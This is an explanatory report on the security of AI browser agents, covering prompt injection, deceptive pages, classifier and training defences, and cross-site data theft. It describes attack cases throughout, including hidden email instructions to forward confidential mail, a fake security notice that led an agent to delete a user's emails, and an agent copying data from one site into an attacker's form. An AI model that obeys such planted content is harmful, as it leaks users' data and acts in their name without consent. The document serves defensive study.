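# Security of AI web agents: open problems and the role of outside security researchers

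## What web agents are and why their security is young

A web agent is an AI system that reads web pages and clicks, types or navigates to carry out a task for a user. It is built around a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, connected to a browser it can operate. A user can ask an agent to compare flights, fill in a long form or answer email. Many of these tasks involve accounts the user is already logged in to, so a misled agent can send messages, spend money or give away private data in the user's name. Companies began releasing web agents to the public in late 2024, and outside researchers have since published many ways to mislead these agents.

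### One task, step by step

Suppose a user asks an agent to read recent emails and draft replies to any meeting requests. The agent works in a loop in which it observes a page, reasons about what to do, acts, and observes the result. *Who Pays the Price?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of attacks on shopping agents, formalizes this loop. The user's task is $x$. At step $t$, the agent receives an observation $o_t$, such as the page's code or a screenshot, and picks an action $a_t$ based on the whole history so far, $h_t = \{x, o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_t\}$.

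In the email task, the user writes only one sentence, $x$. The first observation is the inbox, where the email provider supplies the layout and buttons, but other people wrote the sender names and subject lines. The model reasons that it should open the top message and clicks it. The next observation is the body of that message, written entirely by its sender, who may be a stranger. The agent adds the text to its history, reasons again, and either moves on or opens a reply and types a draft. After ten messages, the history contains the user's sentence, a record of the agent's own steps, and ten messages written by other people, and the model chooses its next action based on all of it.

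Prompt injection exploits this arrangement. An attacker plants text or images in content that the agent will read, and the agent follows the attacker instead of its user. In November 2025, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, used the email task to explain the danger. One message looks like a routine business inquiry but contains text, invisible to the user, instructing the agent to forward confidential mail to an outside address before drafting the replies.

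Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* (August 2025) describes a related attack that worked in the company's own tests. A message posing as a security notice from an employer led Claude to delete the user's emails without asking first. Anthropic then added defences that stopped this particular attack. Attackers do not always need to hide their instructions. Wang and colleagues note that a plainly written instruction in a product review can be enough to divert a shopping agent.

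Other AI systems that read outside documents share the weakness, but Anthropic says browsing makes it worse because any page, advertisement or embedded document can carry an attack, and because an attacker who influences an agent in a browser can use it to do many things, from filling in forms to downloading files.

### Three forms of product

Some agents work in a browser that the vendor (the company that makes the agent) runs on its own machines. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes such a browser, which keeps working after the user closes their laptop. It has its own cookies, the small files that websites use to recognise a logged-in user, and starts with none of the user's logins. When a task needs an account, the user types the password into a form that the model cannot see. This protects the password more than the account, because the session stays open for later tasks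 until it expires.

An extension is an add-on that the user installs in an ordinary browser. Claude in Chrome, for example, acts inside the user's own copy of Google Chrome, with whatever logins are already there. The permissions listed in Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* let it read text on pages, press buttons, take screenshots, switch between tabs and download files. OpenAI sells an extension with similar capabilities.

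Browser makers can also build the agent in. Google did this with Chrome's "auto browse" feature. The model runs in the cloud, while the clicking and typing happen on the user's device, according to 9to5Google's *Chrome rolling out Gemini 3-powered ‘auto browse’ with Google AI Pro* (2026). Microsoft's Copilot Cowork agent opens a hidden tab in the user's Edge browser, where it has the same access to websites as the user. The term "agentic browser" covers both browsers with built-in agents and agents added as extensions.

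The categories overlap. OpenAI offers all three, and its *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* advises users on when to choose each. Anthropic has also put a separate browser inside its desktop app. Anthropic's *Claude gets its own browser in Cowork* explains that users can copy their logins into it site by site, but that banking, email and single sign-on sites are excluded unless the user adds them. Anthropic recommends the extension for working through an inbox, so people tend to do email tasks in the product where the agent works among their other open accounts.

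### From late 2024 to December 2026

Anthropic released "computer use" in October 2024, which let Claude operate a computer by looking at screenshots. OpenAI followed in January 2025 with Operator, an agent that worked in a browser hosted by OpenAI, and the AI search company Perplexity released its Comet browser that July. In late August 2025, Anthropic began piloting its Chrome extension with 1,000 subscribers, as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic pilots experimental Claude AI plugin that can take control of Chrome* (2025) reported. OpenAI released its own browser, ChatGPT Atlas, on 21 October, which Oreskovic (2025), in *OpenAI unveils its Atlas web browser in a bid to supplant Google*, interpreted as a challenge to Google. Atlas's agent mode was at first a preview for paying users.

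Companies soon released web agents more widely. Anthropic (2025) opened the extension to everyone on its expensive Max plan on 24 November 2025 and later to all paid plans, and it declared the product generally available in August 2026. Google launched auto browse for its two most expensive subscriptions on 28 January 2026 and brought it to Android phones in May. In early December 2026 it extended the feature to a cheaper plan in the United States and India, according to *Chrome’s auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier* (McNeal, 2026). New companies are still entering the market. *Swedish startup Strawberry launches AI browser for non-technical teams* (Stanciuc, 2026) covered one such launch in October.

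In *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, OpenAI gave users about 30 days' notice that its Atlas browser would stop working on 9 August 2026, less than ten months after its launch. OpenAI moved the agent features to the ChatGPT desktop app and a Chrome extension. Such turnover makes these products harder to assess. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), computer scientists at the University of Washington, examined seven agentic browsers early in the year for *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* and completed an attack on one of them, Atlas. The shutdown date fell less than four months after they presented the result.

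### What "immature" means here

Ordinary browsers also had poor security once. The main rule that changed this is the same-origin policy, which dates from 1995. It stops a page from one origin (roughly, a website's address) from reading or acting on a page from another. If someone has a bank's site open in one tab and a malicious site in the next, the malicious site cannot read the balance or press the transfer button. The browser's own code enforces the rule at many points, whatever the pages contain.

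Browser makers took a long time to separate websites from one another securely. They first ran everything in one process, then gave each tab its own, and later each site or embedded frame. To maintain that separation, they had to rebuild even basic features such as searching within a page. In the University of Washington's announcement of the study, Franziska Roesner recalls that visiting a bad website in the 1990s could expose a user to attack, whereas people can now safely visit almost any site. Web agents have had only about two years to mature, and their security falls short of the older standard in four respects.

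There is no agreed boundary between instructions and content. In the loop above, the user's request and the stranger's email are in the same history, and Wang and colleagues observe that the agent has no reliable way to treat the request as an instruction and the email as data. The vendors do not dispute this. Google called the problem an "open challenge" when it set out its security design for agents in Chrome, and OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (quoted in Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*).

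The products also differ in design, so learning what is safe in one does little to help a user judge another. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found the seven browsers inconsistent on nearly every capability they tested, and concluded that the way agents fit into existing browser security is "not settled or standardized". The designs ranged from Firefox's AI mode, which passed the model only the text of a page and only when the user pressed a button, to the Claude extension, which could run its own code inside pages. Newer products differ too. According to the instructions OpenAI and Anthropic had online in late November 2026, OpenAI's cloud browser asks by default before it visits any new site, while Claude's side panel starts in a mode that approves actions automatically and stops only when a safety check calls for the user. MacStories' *Anthropic Introduces an In-App Browser for Claude Cowork*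 noted in August that the two companies' in-app browsers also treat login details differently.

No common measure of security exists either. Most published figures are attack success rates, the share of attempted attacks or test scenarios in which the agent does what the attacker wanted, and they depend heavily on who is attacking. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that 1.4% of attacks against its Opus 4.5 model succeeded with the newest safeguards on. By August 2026, its later models blocked every attack in an older test, so the company replaced that test with a harder one that used attacks from professional testers. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports a 16.7% attack success rate on the harder test for Opus 4.5 with the best safeguards of November 2025. The rate was higher because the attacks were better and Anthropic had changed how it graded outcomes, not because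 the model had become weaker.

Wang and colleagues point out a different gap in academic benchmarks, most of which record only whether the injection worked. These benchmarks count an attack that wrecks the user's task the same as one that leaves it completed, although the user is far more likely to notice the first.

Vendors also have no settled way to handle reports from outside. The rest of the software industry has two well-established customs. Under coordinated disclosure, a researcher reports a flaw privately and publishes only after the vendor has had time to fix it. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for reports of flaws that meet published rules. Both customs assume that the researcher and the vendor can recognise a flaw. The same-origin policy makes that fairly easy with ordinary browsers, since a page that reads another site's data has plainly broken a rule.

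Researchers and vendors may not agree that an agent has a security flaw. Roesner and Kohlbrenner gave every vendor more than 60 days' notice and received thoughtful answers from Brave, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic never replied. OpenAI declined the report because it did not contain a complete prompt injection attack. The researchers had deliberately left that out. They assumed that some injection would eventually succeed and studied what the browser would then allow. In *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), the security firm Trail of Bits withheld the names of the products it had broken into because their vendors declined coordinated disclosure.

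### Whether to ship them anyway

"Browser agents aren't ready for the public," David Kohlbrenner said when the University of Washington announced the study. He advised even fairly expert users not to trust an agent in a browser that holds their email or bank credentials. The paper recommends that users avoid agentic browsers for now, though the project's website, where Roesner and Kohlbrenner answer common questions, only asks people to "proceed with caution". Gifts from Microsoft, whose browser was among the more restricted ones tested, partly funded the work. Some critics go further. Shortly before Anthropic's pilot, the programmer Simon Willison wrote that the whole idea of an agentic browser extension is probably "fatally flawed and cannot be built safely", and he repeated this view in *Piloting Claude for Chrome* (2025).

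Vendors argue first that web agents are useful because much office work happens in internal dashboards, old systems and supplier portals that software can't connect to in any other way. An agent that can click can use all of them. A Google vice-president, announcing the December expansion of auto browse, mentioned using it to complete a school lottery form more than ten pages long.

They also say they have released the products in stages. Anthropic's extension went from 1,000 testers to general availability over about a year. In July 2026 OpenAI's cloud browser could not sign in to websites or complete payments, and the company added sign-in later. Vendors expect to learn things at each stage that they could not learn in the laboratory. Anthropic said at the start of its pilot that internal testing could not reproduce the variety of real browsing, and it now trains its models on a library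 of attacks drawn partly from monitoring real use. OpenAI similarly expects rapid response to keep reducing risk even if injection never goes away.

This has some merit. The University of Washington tests date from January and February 2026, before the later safeguards and Anthropic's separate browser, and the vendors' own figures have improved considerably since. But staged release is only as reassuring as the test at each stage is good, and so far each vendor writes its own. Roesner also suspects a less careful motive, competitive pressure, and Anthropic's pilot announcement did cite the rival agents already appearing as a reason for urgency.

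The two sides mostly disagree about what kind of evidence is enough. Vendors point to falling attack rates. Roesner and Kohlbrenner reply that a model's behaviour varies from one run to the next and cannot give the guarantee that a rule in the browser's code can. They also expect little from warnings and approval prompts, because earlier research found that people tire of answering them and do not reliably notice them. Anthropic's general release in August 2026 used a classifier, a second program that checks each proposed action against the user's request, to clear most steps without asking the user. Anthropic still called the extension "risky" on its help page in late November.

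## Why an agent can mistake page content for instructions

The agent's software passes the history of a task to the language model as a single sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words). The user's request and the text of web pages are both part of that sequence.

The software labels each stretch of text with a role, such as user, tool output (which includes web pages) or the model's own reasoning. Vendors train their models to follow the user's instructions and to treat tool output only as information. But the labels are part of the same sequence as the text they mark, and unless the vendor adds a check outside the model, no program confirms that an instruction came from the user before the agent acts on it. How strongly a label affects the model's behavior depends on what the model learned in training.

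Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured this confusion in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five role labels and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the label from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the probe could learn only from the label's effect on that activity. They then applied it to text whose style and label disagreed. The probe still classified a passage that read like a user's request but was labeled as tool output mainly as user text, with a probability of about 88% in one model. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, attacks succeeded far more often when the probe showed more confusion. The model does track the source of text, but it relies heavily on style, which the writer of a page controls. Outsiders can run such probes only on models whose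 internals are public, so the finding may not fully apply to the newest commercial agents.

The problem is older than web agents. When Simon Willison named prompt injection in 2022, people usually pictured a user typing something to subvert the model they were talking to. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) gave the first full account of indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. They argued that an application that retrieves outside content blurs the line between data and instructions, so an attacker without access to the victim's system only has to put text where the model will find it. They demonstrated this on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read whatever page the user had open in the Edge browser, including text the user could not see. They compared a model processing retrieved text to running a stranger's code. They also expected attackers to hide instructions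 in images once models could read them.

### The comparison with SQL injection

Security engineers had seen a similar problem before, called SQL injection. SQL is the language in which programs query databases. If a shop's website pastes a customer's search term into the text of a query, and the term contains SQL of its own, the database may run that as well. A stranger can then read or change the shop's records through the search box.

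Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. The program first sends the database the structure of the query, with a placeholder for the search term, and supplies the term separately. Because the database has already parsed the structure, it treats whatever the customer typed as a value to look up and never as a command. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that this defence does not depend on anyone recognising a malicious query.

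Comparing prompt injection to SQL injection encourages developers to expect a similar cure. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C, calls the comparison dangerous for that reason. David C is a technical director at the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK government body that advises on computer security. The post gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications, one of which contains hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate. In a database, running a command and storing a value are different operations, so engineers can enforce the difference. A language model only predicts the next token from the text so far, so engineers have no separate channel in which to confine the job application.

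David C prefers another old idea, the confused deputy, which is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges for them. Engineers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises organisations to limit what a misled model can do. If they cannot tolerate the remaining risk, they may need to do the job without a language model.

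*Adaptive Evaluation* places prompt injection in the same family as SQL injection. David C and the paper disagree about whether the analogy is useful, but they largely agree that the separation between instructions and data has to come from outside the model, because natural language has no grammar that marks where one stops and the other begins. David C still draws one warning from the history of SQL injection. It dates from the 1990s, but attacks peaked only around 2010, after developers had built vulnerable databases into much of the web.

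Some researchers have tried to build the missing marker into the model. *ASIDE* (2025) changes the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. It rotates the embedding of every data token, so the same word is represented differently in a web page than in a request. A web page's text cannot reproduce the rotation, because the software applies it. Models with this change separated instructions from data better, even without special safety training. But the rotated tokens still enter the same computation as the other tokens, so *ASIDE* makes the separation easier to learn but does not enforce it.

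Even a perfect marker would not settle when an agent should follow instructions on a page. A user who asks an agent to fill in a form, for example, wants it to follow the directions printed on the form. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) observes that a realistic rule has to identify the instructions inside the data and then determine which of them the agent should follow. It describes separating instructions from data as an open research problem, including how to define that separation precisely.

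### Pages that persuade instead of commanding

The attacks described so far directly tell the agent to do something its user did not ask for. A page can also mislead an agent without giving it any command, as a fraudster misleads a person.

*When Bots Take the Bait* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a web agent filled in an online survey. A pop-up said that it needed to verify the participant's identity, and the agent entered and submitted the user's personal details. The paper identifies five kinds of lure: posing as a trusted organisation, creating urgency, saying that most people have already agreed, promising a reward, and slipping an extra step into the task.

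One paper describes each case with two variables. The first, $\alpha$, is 0 if the page's claims contradict information the agent already has and 1 if they do not. The second, $\gamma$, compares the action requested on the page with the user's goal, and is $-1$ if they conflict, $0$ if the action only seems to fit, and $+1$ if it truly fits. Every combination except $(1, +1)$ counts as an attack. The case $(1, 0)$ is especially hard to recognize. For example, a survey with a prize draw asks for a bank card number, nothing in the agent's information contradicts the survey's claims, and filling in the field looks like part of finishing the survey. About two-thirds of the attacks worked in tests on five open-source agents, but all five ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

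Several of the same researchers later removed the lure as well, in *Harness Matters* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Some of its test pages had an out-of-place element, such as a credit card field in a form for choosing courses, but no manipulative text. Agents sometimes filled in the field anyway, and in some set-ups it worked slightly better than explicit attack text. The researchers infer from the logs that familiar attack phrases sometimes trigger the caution that models learn in safety training, while an ordinary-looking field does not. The two commercial agents in the study, from Google and Anthropic, also did worse on deceptive pages than on injected commands.

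The person behind such a page doesn't have to be a criminal. Designers call interfaces "dark patterns" when they manipulate people into actions that benefit the site's owner. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025) gives the example of a shop that adds a service to the customer's cart and hopes nobody notices at checkout. In the tests for *DECEPTICON* (2025), dark patterns fooled 31% of human participants, and *Don't Click That* (2026) gives the corresponding figure for agents as 70%.

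A filter that looks for commands will miss most of these attacks. The card field in the course form contains no text addressed to an agent. The same field would be normal on a checkout page, so a filter would have to compare it with what the user asked for. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people into giving up information or access. The company wrote that catching these attacks with a filter is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

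OpenAI's example was an email that outside researchers reported to it in 2025. The message looked like a routine follow-up from a colleague and stated that the user's assistant already had authority to process employee data. It worked half the time in testing. The email also contained instructions for the agent, so real attacks can combine commands with deception. Other attacks contain no instructions. In August, Willison (2026) accepted a reader's correction that an exploit he had described against a coding agent was not classic prompt injection, because the agent's environment had misled the model and it never followed a malicious instruction.

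### Training the model to resist

Vendors try to improve the model's own judgement. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens the behaviour that earns rewards. Anthropic plants injections in simulated web content and rewards Claude for identifying them and refusing to comply, even when they sound urgent or official. This training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so nothing extra has to run while the user browses.

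OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker, a language model trained with reinforcement learning to find injections that work. The attacker proposes an injection, and a simulator runs the target agent against it and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker then revises the injection and tries again. OpenAI does not show outsiders the reasoning records, which gives its attacker an advantage over real ones. When the attacker finds a new class of injection, OpenAI trains the next version of the agent to resist it.

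In one such case, a user asked the agent only for an out-of-office reply, but a planted email led it to send the user's resignation to their chief executive. After the update, the agent noticed the injection and asked the user what to do, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*.

Training works least well against attacks that differ from the training examples. Ye and colleagues argue that current defences mostly teach a model to recognise familiar attacks, which fails once the wording changes. They distinguish this from correctly perceiving that the text came from a web page, which protects the model whatever the wording.

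*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study by Perplexity and two universities, reports results consistent with that. The study started with injections planted in web pages, most of them collected from live websites. Unchanged, these injections succeeded on at most 4% of tasks against any of seven models acting as agents in a test environment. When a program rewrote each failed injection in response to what the agent had done, the success rate rose to between 31% and 95%, depending on the model.

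Vendors differ on whether people or automated systems are better at finding new attacks. Anthropic wrote in November 2025 that human researchers consistently outperform automated systems at inventing them. A month later, OpenAI reported that its automated attacker had found strategies that had not appeared in its human testing or in outside reports. Both may be right, in which case each method misses attacks that the other could find.

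Chen and colleagues also found that a model can recognise an attack and follow it anyway. They asked each model to classify pages, and separately to carry out a user's task on the same pages. In about three-quarters of the cases where a model followed an injection, it had flagged the same page when asked only to classify it. This is a reason to have a separate program check pages.

### Scanning content first

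A classifier of this kind scores how likely a page is to contain an injection. If the score passes a threshold, the product can block the page, warn the user or change how the agent proceeds. Anthropic scans all untrusted content that reaches Claude and adjusts the model's behaviour when a classifier flags a possible injection.

Chen and colleagues built two small classifiers, one for text and one for screenshots. A classifier trained on unrelated collections of attacked and clean pages might learn irrelevant differences, such as the topics on which attacks tend to appear. The researchers therefore made a clean twin of every attacked page, identical except for the injection, and trained on the pairs by minimising

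$$\frac{C_a + C_b}{2} + \lambda \log\left(1 + e^{\,m - (s_a - s_b)}\right).$$

Here $s_a$ is the classifier's score for the attacked page and $s_b$ is its score for the clean twin. $C_a$ and $C_b$ are the penalties for a wrong verdict on each page considered separately. The last term pushes the attacked page's score at least a margin $m$ above its twin's, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this term.

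False alarms are a serious difficulty in detecting attacks, because honest pages are full of instructions, from button labels to help text. Chen and colleagues tested several general-purpose models as classifiers, and the best of them, GPT-6 Astra, wrongly flagged about 14% of clean pages. Claude Opus 5.5 wrongly flagged under 5% but missed more attacks. The small text classifier did better than both overall, wrongly flagging 1% to 7% of clean pages, depending on the format in which it read them. Even these rates would produce repeated false alarms for an agent that opens hundreds of pages, nearly all of them harmless.

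Few of the suspected injections in the study's data were confirmed. Over about a year, a classifier in Perplexity's own agent flagged some 603,000 pages, and keyword rules brought the collection to more than a million. A panel of three models, voting under a strict rule, confirmed an injection in only 5.3% of the collected pages. Even if the classifier had flagged every confirmed page, only about a tenth of its flags would have been right.

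Classifiers also miss subtle attacks more often than blunt ones, and the size of the gap depends on the page's format. When models read pages as Markdown, a plain-text format, their detection rate fell by about 4 percentage points for blunt orders to ignore earlier instructions and by 14 to 16 points for subtler attacks, such as attempts to override the user's preferences.

Images are a further problem, as Greshake and colleagues expected. An agent working from screenshots can read words inside a picture, but a classifier that reads only the page's text misses them. Some general-purpose models were much worse at finding injections in screenshots than in text. The classifier trained on screenshots, however, did about as well as its text counterpart did on two of three text formats. A vendor can therefore cover images if it builds detection for them, but *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*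 notes that video and audio can also carry instructions.

Attackers can evade classifiers with new wording, just as they can evade a model's training. David C warns against relying on lists of known bad phrases, since attackers can rephrase an instruction in endless ways, and advises buyers to distrust any product that promises to "stop" prompt injection. Classifiers also have difficulty with deceptive pages. Anthropic says its classifiers look for deceptive interface elements, but a classifier would need information about the user's task as well as the page to flag the card field in the course form.

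### Whether the problem can be solved

Both vendors accept that some risk remains despite these defences. OpenAI expects that prompt injection will probably never be fully solved, and says the nature of the attack makes deterministic guarantees "challenging". Anthropic wrote in November 2025 that "no browser agent is immune" and that even a 1% attack success rate is a meaningful risk. Independent specialists largely agreed the following summer. In *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, Poireault (2026) reported that Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of software risks, called prompt injection an "unresolved problem".

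Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, set out to prove that no defence inside such a model can be perfect. Part of the proof concerns how well anyone could tell trusted from untrusted text by looking at the model's internal representations. If the two kinds are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

$$P_e^{\star} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - \text{TV}\right),$$

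where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sets of representations are. It equals 1 if they never overlap. If it equals 0.9, the best possible judge is still wrong 5% of the time. Single words certainly overlap, because a common word has the same embedding wherever it appears. The proof then adds that finite training cannot cover the unlimited number of ways to encode the same message.

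The result has limits. Pant and colleagues assume, but do not prove, that the representations overlap for words in context, which are what the agent acts on. Training might separate these representations enough to make errors very rare, and the theorem sets no minimum error rate. It also does not apply to systems in which a program outside the model authorises actions. The security property it studies concerns changes in how a message is encoded, so a model that satisfied it perfectly could still treat false claims on a web page as true.

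OpenAI argues from experience that people still use the web even though scams have never been fully solved. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* even defines prompt injection as a type of social engineering. In its article on OpenAI's admission, The Decoder objected that the comparison is misleading because scams exploit human weaknesses, which education can reduce, whereas prompt injection exploits a technical flaw that OpenAI is responsible for fixing. The objection is sound for injected commands, since a competent assistant does not take orders from a stranger's email, but it is weaker for deceptive pages, which also fool people.

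Optimists reply that the remaining risk may become small enough to accept. The Decoder later reported, in *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, that Anthropic's Opus 5 model resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios. OpenAI also expects a sufficiently intelligent model to resist social engineering better than a human does, but adds that using one will not always be practical.

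Evidence on whether more capable models are safer is mixed. In the open-source agents that Wu, Chen and colleagues tested, Claude Opus 4.5 resisted deceptive pages better than an older Claude model but followed injected commands somewhat more often. *DECEPTICON* raises the possibility that better reasoning and planning make agents easier to manipulate. A perfect score also applies only to the attacks in the test, and Anthropic has since moved to a harder test.

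A low attack success rate may also be less reassuring than it looks, because attackers can try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Whether that is tolerable depends on what the agent can access. A misled agent that can only compare flight prices wastes some of the user's time, while one with access to a bank account can lose the user's money. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security firm Aikido, told Nolan that testing and automated attack-hunting catch obvious failures but don't change the underlying problem. He wanted much clearer boundaries on what agents may do and whose instructions they follow. By March 2026, OpenAI was recommending that developers design agents so that a successful attack can do only limited damage.

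## How an agent carries access from one website to another

In an ordinary browser, the same-origin policy stops scripts, the programs that web pages run, on an attacker's page from reading a bank's page in another tab. The policy applies even if the attacker's page displays the bank's page in an iframe, a window within a page that shows another page. Many advertisements appear in iframes, and the policy stops them from reading the page around them.

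An agent can carry information between websites that the browser keeps separate. It can read the bank's page because its user wants help with banking, and it can type into the attacker's page because its tasks include filling in pages. If text on the attacker's page misleads the agent into copying the balance there, the attacker gets the balance without defeating any of the browser's protections.

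### What the policy checks

Browsers identify an origin by three parts of a page's address. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, write the origin of a page $w$ as

$$o(w) = (\text{scheme}(w),\ \text{host}(w),\ \text{port}(w)).$$

The scheme is usually http or https, the host is the site's name, and the port is a number that identifies a service on the host's computer. When a script on page $w_k$ tries to access data from page $w_s$, the browser allows it only if their origins match, $o(w_k) = o(w_s)$. All three parts must match, so the http and https versions of the same page have different origins.

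The same-origin policy restricts scripts but lets people move data themselves. A user can copy a delivery address from a shop's site and paste it into a message to a friend. An agent similarly reads one page, keeps the text in its history, and later types some of it into another page, but the user may not have chosen the transfer. No script on the second page requests the first page's data, so the browser never compares the two origins. Roesner and Kohlbrenner conclude that for such agents, the policy is only as strong as the agent's defences against prompt injection.

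### Seven agentic browsers tested by hand

In early 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested what each agent could reach, without trying to write sophisticated attacks. They built small test pages on two domains. Most named an animal that Alice, a fictional person, likes. The researchers opened a page and asked the agent which animals Alice likes. If the answer included an animal that appeared only in an embedded page, the agent had read that page. Other test pages contained hidden text, text that depended on a cookie, or boxes for ordinary text and passwords.

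They used these pages to test what each agent reads (embedded pages, other tabs, hidden text, the user's own typing), what it does (typing on instructions from the user or from a page, running its own code), and what it carries over from earlier conversations. The following results matter most for crossing between sites.

| Product in early 2026 | Read an embedded page from another site | Read a tab from another site | Typed into a page at the user's request | Used past chats across tabs |
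|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas | No | Only through chat memory | With permission | Yes |
| ChatGPT Atlas, agent mode | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Gemini in Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes, in auto browse | Yes |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | No |
| Copilot in Edge | No | Yes | No | No |
| Firefox AI mode | No | No | No | No |
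| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | Yes |

Each product read either all embedded pages, whatever site they came from, or none of them, which does not match the same-origin policy. Only Comet followed the policy for tabs, reading other tabs from the same site but not from different ones. Every agent read pages as they appeared to the logged-in user. Atlas in agent mode and Claude for Chrome could also read a password the user had typed, even though the page displayed it as dots.

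Roesner and Kohlbrenner carried out a complete data theft on Atlas in agent mode. The user asked only for a summary of a page, but the agent entered the content of an embedded page from another site into a form that the attacker controlled. The theft also worked in the other direction, with the embedded page taking content from the page around it. This second version is more worrying because ordinary pages routinely embed other companies' advertisements, whereas most sites that hold private data now prevent other sites from embedding them or don't show private data when embedded. The researchers used a simplified injection, so the demonstration is better evidence of what a misled Atlas agent could do than of how easily an attacker could mislead it.

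Gemini in Chrome, Claude for Chrome and Comet met the same preconditions, since each could read content from another site and type into pages. The researchers did not find an injection that worked on any of them. All three agents declined when the researchers asked them to do whatever a page said, though a more sophisticated injection might still succeed.

An attacker could also use the same access to forge actions. A page on one site could get the agent to fill in and submit a form on another site where the user is logged in. Claude for Chrome was the most powerful product in this respect because it could run its own code inside any page. In one demonstration, instructions in an embedded page led it to alter the surrounding page, but only after the user confirmed the action. On their website, Roesner and Kohlbrenner caution against this extension in particular. They describe Brave, Edge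 and Firefox as having more limited agents but stronger security.

The researchers recorded a behaviour if they saw it once, but recorded its absence only after at least three attempts in fresh chats. A "no" in the table therefore means that a few attempts failed, and a different request might have worked. The researchers also could not always tell why an agent did not do something. Firefox displays the text it sends to the model, so they could see that embedded pages were missing from it. With Edge they had only Copilot's answers, which suggested that it had no information that the embedded pages existed. Atlas without agent mode sometimes described embedded pages in early trials and later stopped, so its restriction may have come from the model's training. The cause matters because a clever injection might overcome a trained refusal but cannot get past a limit in the browser's design.

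The products have also changed. Gemini gained the ability to type into pages, through auto browse, while the study was still under way. Atlas no longer exists. The table describes the products as they were in early 2026, so it is a poor guide to which is safest today.

### Classifying the failures

Trail of Bits, which broke into several agentic browsers, offers a more general way to describe what went wrong. Its model divides the system into four trust zones, between which data should not move without a check:

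- the chat context, which holds the conversation and the agent's working state
- third-party servers, where the language model usually runs
- browsing origins, meaning the websites the user visits, each a separate zone with its own private data
- the external network, which includes attackers' pages and documents

Each tool a vendor gives an agent opens a path between zones. Trail of Bits groups the dangerous paths into four kinds of violation.

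| Violation | Where the data goes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Injection | From the external network into the chat | The agent opens a page or PDF that contains an attacker's text |
| Context in | From a website into the chat | The agent reads the user's messages or browsing history |
| Reverse context in | From the chat into a website or the user's browsing data | The agent logs the user in somewhere |
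| Context out | From the chat to the external network | The agent makes a request that an attacker can observe |

The violations do more harm in combination. Injection alone can plant a falsehood that the agent repeats to the user, as Trail of Bits showed with a document containing invented history. Injection combined with reverse context in let a malicious page silently log the user in to the attacker's account, where the user might then have entered private information. Injection combined with context out leaks the conversation. Adding context in extends the leak to data from any site where the user is logged in, as in the theft from the bank's page.

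In the University of Washington's table, Copilot in Edge could read tabs from different sites, which is context in under this model, but could not type into pages, the most obvious form of context out. Limiting typing may not be enough to stop data from leaving, however. Trail of Bits counts every tool that can make a web request as context out, and its testers got data out of agents that could contact only approved sites.

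Trail of Bits compares these attacks to two old website flaws that web developers spent years building defences against. In cross-site scripting, an attacker gets a script to run as though it belonged to someone else's site. In cross-site request forgery, a malicious page makes the browser send a request to another site using the victim's login. Trail of Bits did not name the products it tested, so outsiders can't tell how many there were or whether the vendors have since fixed them.

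### When the attacker bypasses the model

An agent can also cross between sites without misreading anything. Modern browsers run each site in its own process, a separately contained program, so that an attacker who takes over one page's process cannot reach other sites. In *Site Isolation is Dead*, Lee, Keum and colleagues (2026) studied how agents fit into this arrangement by examining two open-source agentic browsers and seven Chrome extensions, one of which has six million users.

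In these products, a protected background process receives the user's requests and runs the agent, while pages run in untrusted processes. These processes have to exchange messages so that the agent can read the pages. Lee and colleagues assumed that an attacker had already taken over a page's process through a memory bug in the browser. The attacker could then send the background process forged requests, which it accepted as the user's. The attacker could also read stored data such as past conversations and the keys that give access to the language model. All nine products were vulnerable. In one demonstration, the attack retrieved an unpublished paper from a conference website and sent deceptive emails in the victim's name.

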